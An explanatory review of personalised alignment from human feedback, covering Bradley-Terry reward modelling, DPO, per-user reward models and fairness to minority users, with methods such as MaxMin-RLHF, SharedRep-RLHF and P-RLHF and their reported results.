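# Personalised alignment from human feedback: learning each user's preferences from little data, and fairness to minorities

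## How preference feedback becomes a reward model and a policy

Personalised alignment aims to make a language model behave as the person using it would prefer, whereas most training targets what people in general prefer. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a model that merely continues text into a usable assistant. People compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers use those choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response by how much people would like it. They then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to collect reward.

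Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, ignoring who made them. Where people disagree, this pooled reward model reflects the majority's preferences at the expense of minority users. Minority users here are people whose preferences differ systematically from the majority's, whether or not they belong to a disadvantaged group. The alternative is a per-user reward model, whose scores depend on who is asking. This is hard to fit because a developer can collect many comparisons in total and still have only a few from any one person.

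### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference comparison records which of two responses to a prompt a given person preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found that comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips a second or two long and typically needed three to five seconds to choose. Some collectors also ask how confident people are in their choice. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

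Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Most work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x,y) for the reward. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response with a reward 1 higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one with a reward 3 higher has a 95% chance. Chess uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings in the same way, to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

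Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response in each comparison and y_l for the other, this amounts to minimising

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

A comparison that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 adds about 0.05 to this sum, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. In practice r is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Researchers usually test it by measuring reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

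Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 70 choose y. The best-fitting lead for y is log(70/30), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing y. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that the probability fitted by a pooled reward model equals the vote share on the training data. The fit is the same whether each person has a 70% chance of choosing y or 70 people always choose y and 30 never do, so pooled data cannot distinguish these two populations.

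### Why only differences in reward count

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 50 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Christiano and colleagues handled this by rescaling their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread.

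Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of a person's rewards reflects how consistently they choose. If someone picks the shorter of two responses 73% of the time, the gap between the two rewards is 1. If they pick it every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. This caused a problem in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), where the rewards learned for different users had vastly different scales, which hampered the training of a single policy for all of them. The researchers replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to the others in the data. This puts every user's rewards between 0 and 1, but we can't tell from comparisons whether 0.8 for one person represents as much benefit as 0.8 for another, which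 matters when adding up the rewards of several users.

### From reward to policy

In the modern two-stage procedure, a reward model learns from comparisons and a policy then learns from the reward model. This procedure goes back to Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. They taught one agent to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. They credited the basic idea to earlier work on much smaller problems and made it work with deep neural networks. In their system the two stages ran at the same time, with the policy producing new clips for people to compare while the reward model learned from the comparisons.

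Developers of language models more often run the stages in sequence. They fine-tune a model on good examples, collect comparisons of its outputs, fit the reward model, and only then optimise the policy. A policy trained on reward alone could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from the first step:

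maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy close to responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

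This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL penalty is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Leaving out Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt, gives the usual short form, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

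If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1, the optimal policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce that one when β = 1, about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1, and 1.1 times as likely when β = 10. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels against Z(x), so it doesn't matter that the rewards have no fixed zero point. Doubling all of a user's rewards, however, has the same effect as halving β. If two people have the same tastes but one answers more consistently, the differences between that person's learned rewards will be larger, and their policy will move further from the reference model.

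Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text, so developers approach π* by reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a more direct method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solve the formula for the reward, obtaining r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, which leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train. For personalisation, an explicit reward model still has the advantage that it can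 score any model's responses for any user.

### Adding the user

Personalisation adds the user, u, to the reward, so r(x,y) becomes r(x,y,u). The choice model is now P(y preferred to y′ | x,u) = σ(r(x,y,u) − r(x,y′,u)), and the likelihood, the penalty and the formula for the best policy carry over with u added. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to include u. A developer can train a separate reward model for each user, put a user ID in front of the prompt, or learn a vector that represents the user and feed it to a shared model.

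Every entry in the dataset must then record who made the comparison. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call this "a small extra requirement", since the label can be an anonymous number and whoever collected the data knew at the time who made each comparison. The requirement is harder to meet when using data that others have already published. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, list missing annotator IDs among the gaps in existing feedback datasets. Each person also has to answer more than once, or there is nothing to infer their tastes from.

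Barreto and colleagues use a game to show how much the extra user label can help. Let p_u be the probability that user u prefers y to y′. If a player must pick a response before learning who the user is, the largest fraction of users they can satisfy on average is max(mean p_u, 1 − mean p_u). If the player picks afterwards, the largest fraction is the mean of max(p_u, 1 − p_u), which is never smaller. If 60% of users always want the brief answer and 40% always want the long one, the two figures are 60% and 100%. If every user wants the brief answer 60% of the time, both figures are 60%, so knowing the user doesn't help.

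### Acting on a per-user reward

A reward model only scores text, so a developer still has to turn the scores into behaviour. The most direct way is to train a policy for each user. This needs no new methods, but it requires a training run and a stored set of weights per person. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical even with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights stored instead of a full copy of the model. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of policies by training one per preference, such as "concise" or "friendly", and averaging the weights of the relevant policies when a user asks for a combination. The number of training runs then grows linearly with the number of preferences, instead of exponentially as it would with a separate run for every combination, but someone has to name the preferences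 in advance.

A second way is to train one policy that takes a representation of the user as an extra input. Li and colleagues place learned user vectors in front of the prompt. In one of their set-ups, these vectors and their supporting parts have well under a tenth as many trainable parameters as the language model. The most demanding part is the single training run, which has to cover the whole range of users. A new user who supplies no description gets a generic vector and so generic behaviour. Poddar and colleagues avoid this by inferring the vector from a new user's answers to a few comparisons. They trained such policies for simulated robots, but their language experiments tested only the reward model.

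Developers can also leave the policy as it is and choose among its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the per-user reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Barreto and colleagues did this with n up to 40. Only the reward model needs training, and a change in the user's scores takes effect at once. But every request requires n generations and n scorings, and the user can only receive responses that the unmodified model would write.

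Guiding generation token by token removes some of that waste. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the formula for the best policy implies a rule for each step. Let s be the text so far and a a candidate for the next token. Then

π(a | x,s,u) ∝ π_ref(a | x,s) · E[exp(r(x,y,u)/β)],

where the average runs over the complete responses y that the reference model might go on to write after s and a. Tokens that tend to lead to text this user likes become more probable. The difficulty is the average. An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, so the developer must either train a second model to predict the final score from a fragment or sample many continuations, and then repeat the calculation for several candidates at every step. Generation slows down accordingly, and errors in the predictions accumulate over a long response.

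Switching between users takes even less work if each user's reward is a weighted sum of reward features, which are scores on a small set of learned qualities that all users share. Only a short list of weights is then specific to each user. Barreto and colleagues note that existing methods can use these weights to build a suitable policy at the moment of use. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) represent users in the same way. They report inferring a person's reward from 10 responses and aligning the output to it without a separate model for each user.

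### The datasets

Five datasets recur in experiments on these methods. Two record the choices of real people and three simulate them.

| Dataset | Who makes the choices | Users | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Real people: hired labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Typically the 5 or 10 busiest annotators | Uneven; about 179,000 samples in all |
| PRISM | Real people in live conversations with 21 language models | 1,500 | About 18 turns with rated responses |
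| PersonalLLM | Simulated: weighted mixtures of 10 reward models | As many as the experimenter wants | Up to 28 pairs for each of 10,402 prompts |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated: GPT-4 choosing according to a stated preference | 6 | Roughly 9,000 |
| UltraFeedback-P | Simulated: each user ranks by one quality, such as honesty | 2 or 4 | About 4,000 with two users, 7,500 with four |

A dataset with real annotators may still contain artificial preferences. For Reddit TL;DR, Li and colleagues kept the IDs of the ten busiest workers but replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Dong and colleagues used the original choices of five annotators and found that a majority vote matches between 81% and 87% of each person's decisions, which leaves little for personalisation to add.

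The simulated datasets differ in how much their users disagree, mostly by design. P-SOUPS has three pairs of opposing preferences: elementary or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. At least one user dissents on every comparison. For UltraFeedback-P, Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. PersonalLLM is closer to an ordinary population. Dong and colleagues used eight of the reward models as users and found at least one dissenter on 87% of comparisons, but 30% or more of the users dissented on only 16%. One of the eight agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. They count any user who agrees with it less than 50% of the time as a minority user.

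Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike people, so a method that learns a simulated user's preferences from a few answers may need more answers from a person. Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a testing ground for methods and do not claim that they faithfully depict human behaviour. PRISM is the best of the five for checking realism. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries, steered many of the conversations towards values and controversy, and had participants rate each response on a sliding scale that researchers can convert into comparisons. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. PRISM has about 18 rated turns per person, and Dong and colleagues judged it too small to model individual annotators effectively.

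## The fairness case against one reward model for everyone, from 2023

A pooled reward model can correctly capture how many people prefer each response and still lead to a policy that serves only the majority. Suppose 80% of users always prefer response A and 20% always prefer response B. The fitted reward for A is then higher by ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β produces A with odds of exp(1.39/β) to 1. With β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, the same as the split among users. With β = 0.1 they are 4^10 to 1, about a million to one, so a fifth of users almost never get the response they prefer.

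Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so more data for a pooled model won't fix it. The effect is weaker for narrow majorities. If 51% prefer A, the odds are only 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.1, but they reach 55 to 1 at β = 0.01, and with no penalty the policy produces A every time. The reference model can add further bias. If it already gives A a probability of 90%, the odds in the 80/20 example are 36 to 1 even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion as a sign that language models behave this way.

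Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. On two small language models, this reduced their measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But a policy that matches overall preferences can still fail to give individual users what they want. If 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer B, the policy gives every user A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Overall, 68% of responses satisfy the person who asked, compared with 80% if the policy always produces A.

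Barreto and colleagues describe the same dilemma with an almost even split, 51% to 49%. Always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of users always unhappy, and sampling in proportion to the vote leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone who has a firm preference. Without that knowledge, it can satisfy at most 51% of users in this example and 80% in the earlier one. In both cases, the gain from knowing the user goes entirely to the minority.

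### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two possible responses, a pooled reward model doesn't always rank the majority's favourite first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how it ranks them. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator had to apply (such as helpfulness or harmlessness), and momentary lapses of judgement.

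Their main theorem is that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, provided that it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate scores a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here the Borda count of a response a is

BC(a) = the average, over the other responses b, of P(a preferred to b),

where the probability covers everyone who might make the comparison.

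Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences under such a rule. In this example, if the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

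The Borda count also takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages each person's percentile rank for a response, whereas expected utility averages the benefit each person gets from it. In their example, a company's chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward model therefore scores that information low, and the chatbot gives less of it. This is slightly better for most users but badly hurts students who need the grant to afford college. With invented numbers, if the information leaves 80% of students 1 unit worse off each and the other 20% 20 units better off each, the average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units, even though the information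 loses the vote by four to one.

The pooled ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover expected utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also don't recommend simply giving strong feelings their full weight. That would help the low-income students here, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

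A per-user reward model avoids weighing one group of students against the other, because it can lead to information about the grant being shown only to those who want it. It still has to learn from students' choices who wants the information, and a student who has never heard of the grant may not choose to read about it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a more modest remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that the score depends on hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful response on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy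 on harmless prompts. Poddar and colleagues note that the method can capture uncertainty about a response but can't accurately predict the reward for a particular user.

### An impossibility result and its remedy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model cannot fit groups with different preferences, and they derive a minimum for the error. Write η for a group's share of the population and ε for how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups and one pair of responses, ε is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A. The parameters of the pooled reward model must then differ from those of the group's own reward model by at least

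ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where D limits the size of the features from which the model computes its scores. In the 80/20 example ε is 1 for both groups, so the minimum error is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

A second theorem extends this to the policy's alignment gap, which is the reward that a group loses, by its own standards, when it gets the pooled policy instead of one optimised for it. This gap also has a minimum that more data can't remove, and the minimum grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. It doesn't show whether the minimum is large enough to matter, so Chakraborty and colleagues ran experiments.

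The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, trained to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. The policy trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The minority lost out even though the two preferences hardly conflict, since a review can be both short and positive.

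The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and varied the ratio between two groups of simulated users with opposing preferences from *Personalized Soups*.

| Majority to minority | Pooled model's accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 2:1, the pooled reward model predicts the minority's preferences no better than chance, and at 10:1 it does worse. A developer who measured accuracy only over the whole population wouldn't notice. Average accuracy weighted by group size is about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1, because the minority's falling accuracy counts for less as the minority shrinks.

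Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on these rewards, and GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B from each group's point of view. At 10:1, the pooled policy won only 45% or 46% of the minority's comparisons on each of the three pairs of opposing preferences, so those users would have been slightly better off without the preference training. The test had only 50 prompts, so a difference of five percentage points is just two or three responses, but the pooled policy also won less than half of the minority's comparisons on all three pairs at 6:1.

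Their remedy, also called MaxMin-RLHF, trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

maximise over π the minimum over u of E[r_u(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where u now stands for a group. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Since nobody tells the developer who belongs to which group, the method begins by sorting the users. It starts with several reward models, places each user with the one that best explains their choices, refits each model to its own users, and repeats. In the experiments every user was in the right group after four rounds. Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest expected reward and taking a step that raises that group's reward.

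The resulting policies won between 54.5% and 60% of comparisons for every group. Their reward models were trained on an even split of users, so the fairest baseline is the pooled policy at 1:1. They beat it for all six groups, by between 1 and 8 percentage points.

A single policy can do little for people who want opposite things. In the 80/20 example, if a preferred response counts as 1 and the other as 0, the worst-off group does best when the policy picks each response half the time, so everyone gets what they want half the time. The method must also compare rewards between groups, but people's choices don't determine the zero point of those rewards. If one group's scores are too high, that group looks better off than it is, and training gives it too little weight. Putting the worst-off group first is only one of several possible aggregation rules.

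### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone, so a small group gets a poor reward model. This limits the benefit of optimising for the worst-off group when that group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) ran a version of the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. Smaller minorities got worse results, and a minority needed a share of about 20% to come close to parity with the majority.

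Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the same objective but learns a set of reward features from everybody's comparisons. Each group then needs only its own weights on those features, which still have to be learned from that group's answers. The researchers derive upper limits on the error in a group's reward model. With shared features, the limit shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, rather than the group's own number as it does with separate models. If a group supplies 1% of the data, the limit with separate models is about ten times the limit with shared features, leaving aside constants and differences in how the two limits measure error.

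The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and grade-school maths problems. In the maths test, the majority mainly wanted brief answers and the minority mainly wanted explanations through guiding questions. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the average score of each policy's responses by the minority's standards.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
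|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Policy trained on the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helped minorities of every size tested on film reviews. In the maths test, it doubled the score of a 5% minority but did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities of 15% and 20%. A likely reason is that a group with enough data of its own gains little from other people's data and loses some flexibility by having to use the same features. Separate models scored higher in maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. Neither method came close to a policy trained on the true rewards.

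### Data efficiency as a condition of fairness

Personalisation to individuals is the extreme case of this problem, because every user is a group of one. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that methods which add parameters for each user deliberately add only a few, so that tens of comparisons are enough to fit them. According to *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), more accurate and data-efficient personalised reward models help preserve preferences "that might otherwise be overlooked".

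1. Preferences differ, and a pooled reward model fits minority users worst.
2. A minority user therefore depends on having a reward model that reflects their own preferences.
3. Most users supply only a few comparisons.
4. With so few, a reward model has to rely mainly on what it has learned from other people, most of whom share the majority's preferences.
5. This works for typical users from the start, whereas minority users must supply more answers before the model is equally good for them.

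If this is right, minority users benefit most from methods that need fewer answers, because a method that needs many leaves them, in practice, with the majority's reward model.

The fourth step is the least obvious, and a simple illustration with invented numbers shows how it works. Let a single number stand for how much a user likes detailed answers, with negative values for people who prefer brief ones. The population mean is +1, and one minority user has a true value of −1. Each answer from this user is a noisy measurement of that value. A standard way to estimate it is to take a weighted average:

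estimate = (k·μ + n·m)/(k + n).

Here μ is the population mean, m is the mean of the user's n measurements, and k is the number of observations that the population mean counts for. With k = 10, the estimate is +1 before the user has answered anything. After 5 answers it is on average (10 − 5)/15 = +0.33, so the system still gives detailed answers to someone who dislikes them. The average estimate is zero after 10 answers, −0.33 after 20, and still only −0.8 after 90. For a typical user, whose true value is +1, the estimate is correct with no data.

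Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage. *Hierarchical Modeling and Shrinkage for User Session Length Prediction in Media Streaming* (2018) applies the same formula to the time people spend on a streaming service, and notes that the pull is strongest for users with few recorded sessions. Shrinkage stops the estimate from swinging with every noisy answer. The best value of k is the variance of the noise in one answer divided by the variance of true preferences between users. Setting k to 2 would bring the minority user's estimate to −0.43 after 5 answers, but if answers really are noisy, it would make estimates worse on average across the population. So a method can be the best available on average and still err in a predictable direction for particular people.

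Neural reward models don't use this formula, but *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in their training. The training loss adds up errors over the whole dataset, so common preferences push the model's parameters more often and more consistently than rare ones do. Minority users also supply few examples showing where their preferences diverge. Zhao and colleagues find that even per-user reward models are less accurate for these users.

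### Which minority preferences deserve weight

Minority users in this argument need not be disadvantaged, and Zhao and colleagues stress that a rare pattern of preferences need not be tied to demographics. A well-paid engineer who wants terse answers full of notation may be in the minority. The argument supports equal quality of service, a weaker claim than the one in the Pell Grant example, where the people who lose out are poor and the stakes are high.

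The two kinds of minority overlap. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that preference datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, so preferences that are common in the world can be rare in the data. She adds that a user may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once, and then gets a model that is wrong on all three. Being in the minority on something is also very common. If people split 80/20 on 20 unrelated matters of taste, only about 1% would side with the majority every time. Most people would benefit a little from a model that quickly learns where they differ, even if few count as minority users overall.

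Some recorded disagreement doesn't reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from feedback data, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This complicates the fairness argument, because a method that adapts after a handful of answers may be adapting to careless ones. However, removing inconsistent annotators is not the same as removing unusual ones, because someone can consistently disagree with the majority.

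According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), how outliers should be treated depends on the annotators' role. Treating them as noise can make sense if annotators are applying the designers' own standards, but if annotators are speaking for a population, it can cause what the paper calls majoritarian collapse, a failure to take account of minority preferences when ethics requires it.

Other minority preferences are genuine but harmful. A user may want racist jokes, or medical misinformation that confirms what they already believe, and a data-efficient reward model would learn this as quickly as a taste for short answers. Gârbacea, who supports personalisation, separates behaviour that mainly affects the user from behaviour that affects others. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can vary freely. Value-laden topics need safeguards such as user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical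 information and harm to third parties should follow the same rules for everyone. Some of these boundaries will be hard to draw, since a change of emphasis can mislead as much as a false statement. Accepting them narrows the fairness argument but doesn't defeat it, because most of the examples in this literature concern length, tone and difficulty.

One might also object that pooled models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people, so personalisation may add too little to be worthwhile. Gârbacea replies that overall satisfaction hides large differences between users, and that people who have never used a personalised model can't tell what they are missing. The 10:1 experiment supports the first point, since accuracy for the minority fell sharply while overall accuracy remained steady. The second point is harder to assess without testing personalised models with real users.

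### Separate models or shared ones

A developer could avoid the pull towards the majority by fitting a separate reward model to each user's answers alone. In the shrinkage example, this means setting k to 0, which makes the expected estimate −1 from the first answer. But a reward model has to learn far more than one number. In the error limit that Mukherjee and colleagues use for separate models, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a model that learns weights for 1,000 features needs about a hundred times as many answers as one that learns weights for 10. Few people would answer thousands of questions before using an assistant, and minority users would have to answer as many as everyone else.

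Training a separate model for each group would require less data from each person. But Zhao and colleagues object that multiple models raise storage and deployment costs, and that the system usually doesn't know which group a new user belongs to.

Even partly separate models can reduce accuracy when data is scarce. *Aplaud* (2026) reports a test of a method that gives each user some parameters of their own. With only 10% of each user's data, the method was less accurate than a model with no personalisation on both datasets tested. Barreto and colleagues conclude from theory that where users largely agree, a reward model that ignores who they are may need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, one that helps some people and hurts nobody. These results suggest that this holds only if the system uses the pooled model until it knows enough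 about a user. However, the pooled model works badly for minority users.

The solution is to use other people's data to learn how preferences vary as well as what they are on average. Suppose a developer knows from past users that 80% are of a type that chooses detailed answers 73% of the time, and that 20% are of a type that chooses brief ones 73% of the time. Each choice of a brief answer multiplies the odds that a new user belongs to the second type by 2.7, and each choice of a detailed one divides them by 2.7. On average, a minority user needs about 3 choices to bring the odds to even, or about 10 if the second type makes up only 1% of users. Users of a rarer type still have to make more choices, but far fewer than if the developer learned each person's preferences from nothing. This works only if the training data includes enough people of the rarer type for the developer to know that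 it exists.

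## The first reward models and policies fitted to individual users, 2024

Two systems from 2024 train most of the model on everyone's comparisons and keep only a small part specific to each user. Li and colleagues learned a vector for each user in the training data. Poddar and colleagues trained a network that computes such a vector from a few of the user's answers, so their system can also serve people who were not in the training data.

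### P-RLHF: a learned vector for each user

Li and colleagues call their framework personalised RLHF, or P-RLHF. A language model first turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. P-RLHF's user vectors are extra embeddings, usually ten per user, placed in front of the prompt. They don't correspond to actual words, and training adjusts them to fit each user's choices. If users have also described themselves or what they want in writing, P-RLHF puts the ordinary embeddings of that text in front too.

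The developer has to decide how different users' embeddings relate to each other. In the individualised version, user u has the embedding

e_u = e_0 + o_u,

where e_0 is a generic embedding common to all users and o_u is a personal offset. In the cluster version,

e_u = w_u1·v_1 + … + w_uK·v_K,

where all users share the embeddings v_1 to v_K and only the K weights belong to user u. With 1,500 users and K = 10, the system learns 10 embeddings and 15,000 weights instead of 1,500 separate embeddings. One person's answers then also improve the shared embeddings that everyone else relies on.

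The loss uses every comparison twice, once with the embedding of the person who made it and once with the generic one. Writing u_0 for a user about whom nothing is known, it is

L = −Σ [α·log σ(r(x,y_w,u) − r(x,y_l,u)) + (1 − α)·log σ(r(x,y_w,u_0) − r(x,y_l,u_0))].

The part weighted by α fits the individual user. The rest is the ordinary loss of a pooled reward model, and it trains e_0, which is used for new users, to represent what users prefer overall. Li and colleagues mostly set α to 0.5. In one experiment, raising it to 1 increased accuracy for known users from 91% to 94%, but accuracy for new users fluctuated wildly during training.

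This loss produces a reward model, but Li and colleagues trained the policy directly in their experiments. They replaced each reward with β·log(π(y|x,u)/π_ref(y|x)), as in DPO, and called the result P-DPO.

Their argument for personalising starts from the result that a pooled reward model reproduces the vote share. They call this majority voting, because the response with more than half of the votes gets the higher reward for everybody. They also prove that the minority's preferences are further from the pooled estimate than the majority's. Suppose a majority with share s chooses response y with probability p_1 and the minority chooses it with probability p_2. The pooled probability is s·p_1 + (1 − s)·p_2, which is wrong by s·|p_1 − p_2| for the minority and by (1 − s)·|p_1 − p_2| for the majority. If the two groups always make opposite choices, the errors are 0.7 for the minority and 0.3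 for the majority at a 70/30 split, and 0.9 and 0.1 at 90/10.

### How well P-RLHF worked

The cleanest test used the Reddit summaries. Seven workers always preferred the longer summary, and three always preferred the shorter. Li and colleagues measured how often each trained model's implicit reward ranked each pair of summaries correctly.

| Model | Majority workers | Minority workers | Workers not in training |
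|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, individual offsets | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, 5 clusters | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, 2 clusters | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

The pooled model was wrong about the minority three times out of four, and personal embeddings fixed this completely. They also helped the majority, because the model no longer had to fit contradictory labels with the same prediction. The result for two clusters is odd, since two shared embeddings should have been enough for data with exactly two kinds of worker. Training evidently didn't find them reliably, and accuracy varied a lot among minority workers. With 40 workers instead of 10, individual offsets still reached 93% on known workers.

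The policy wrote long summaries for the majority but empty ones for the three minority workers, producing the end-of-text marker immediately. Li and colleagues had predicted this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if someone always picks the shorter text, their reward keeps rising as the text shrinks, so the best summary has length zero. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the policy had extrapolated correctly from the rule that shorter is always better. Real readers who like short summaries still want some text, and their comparisons between two reasonable summaries might not reveal how short is too short.

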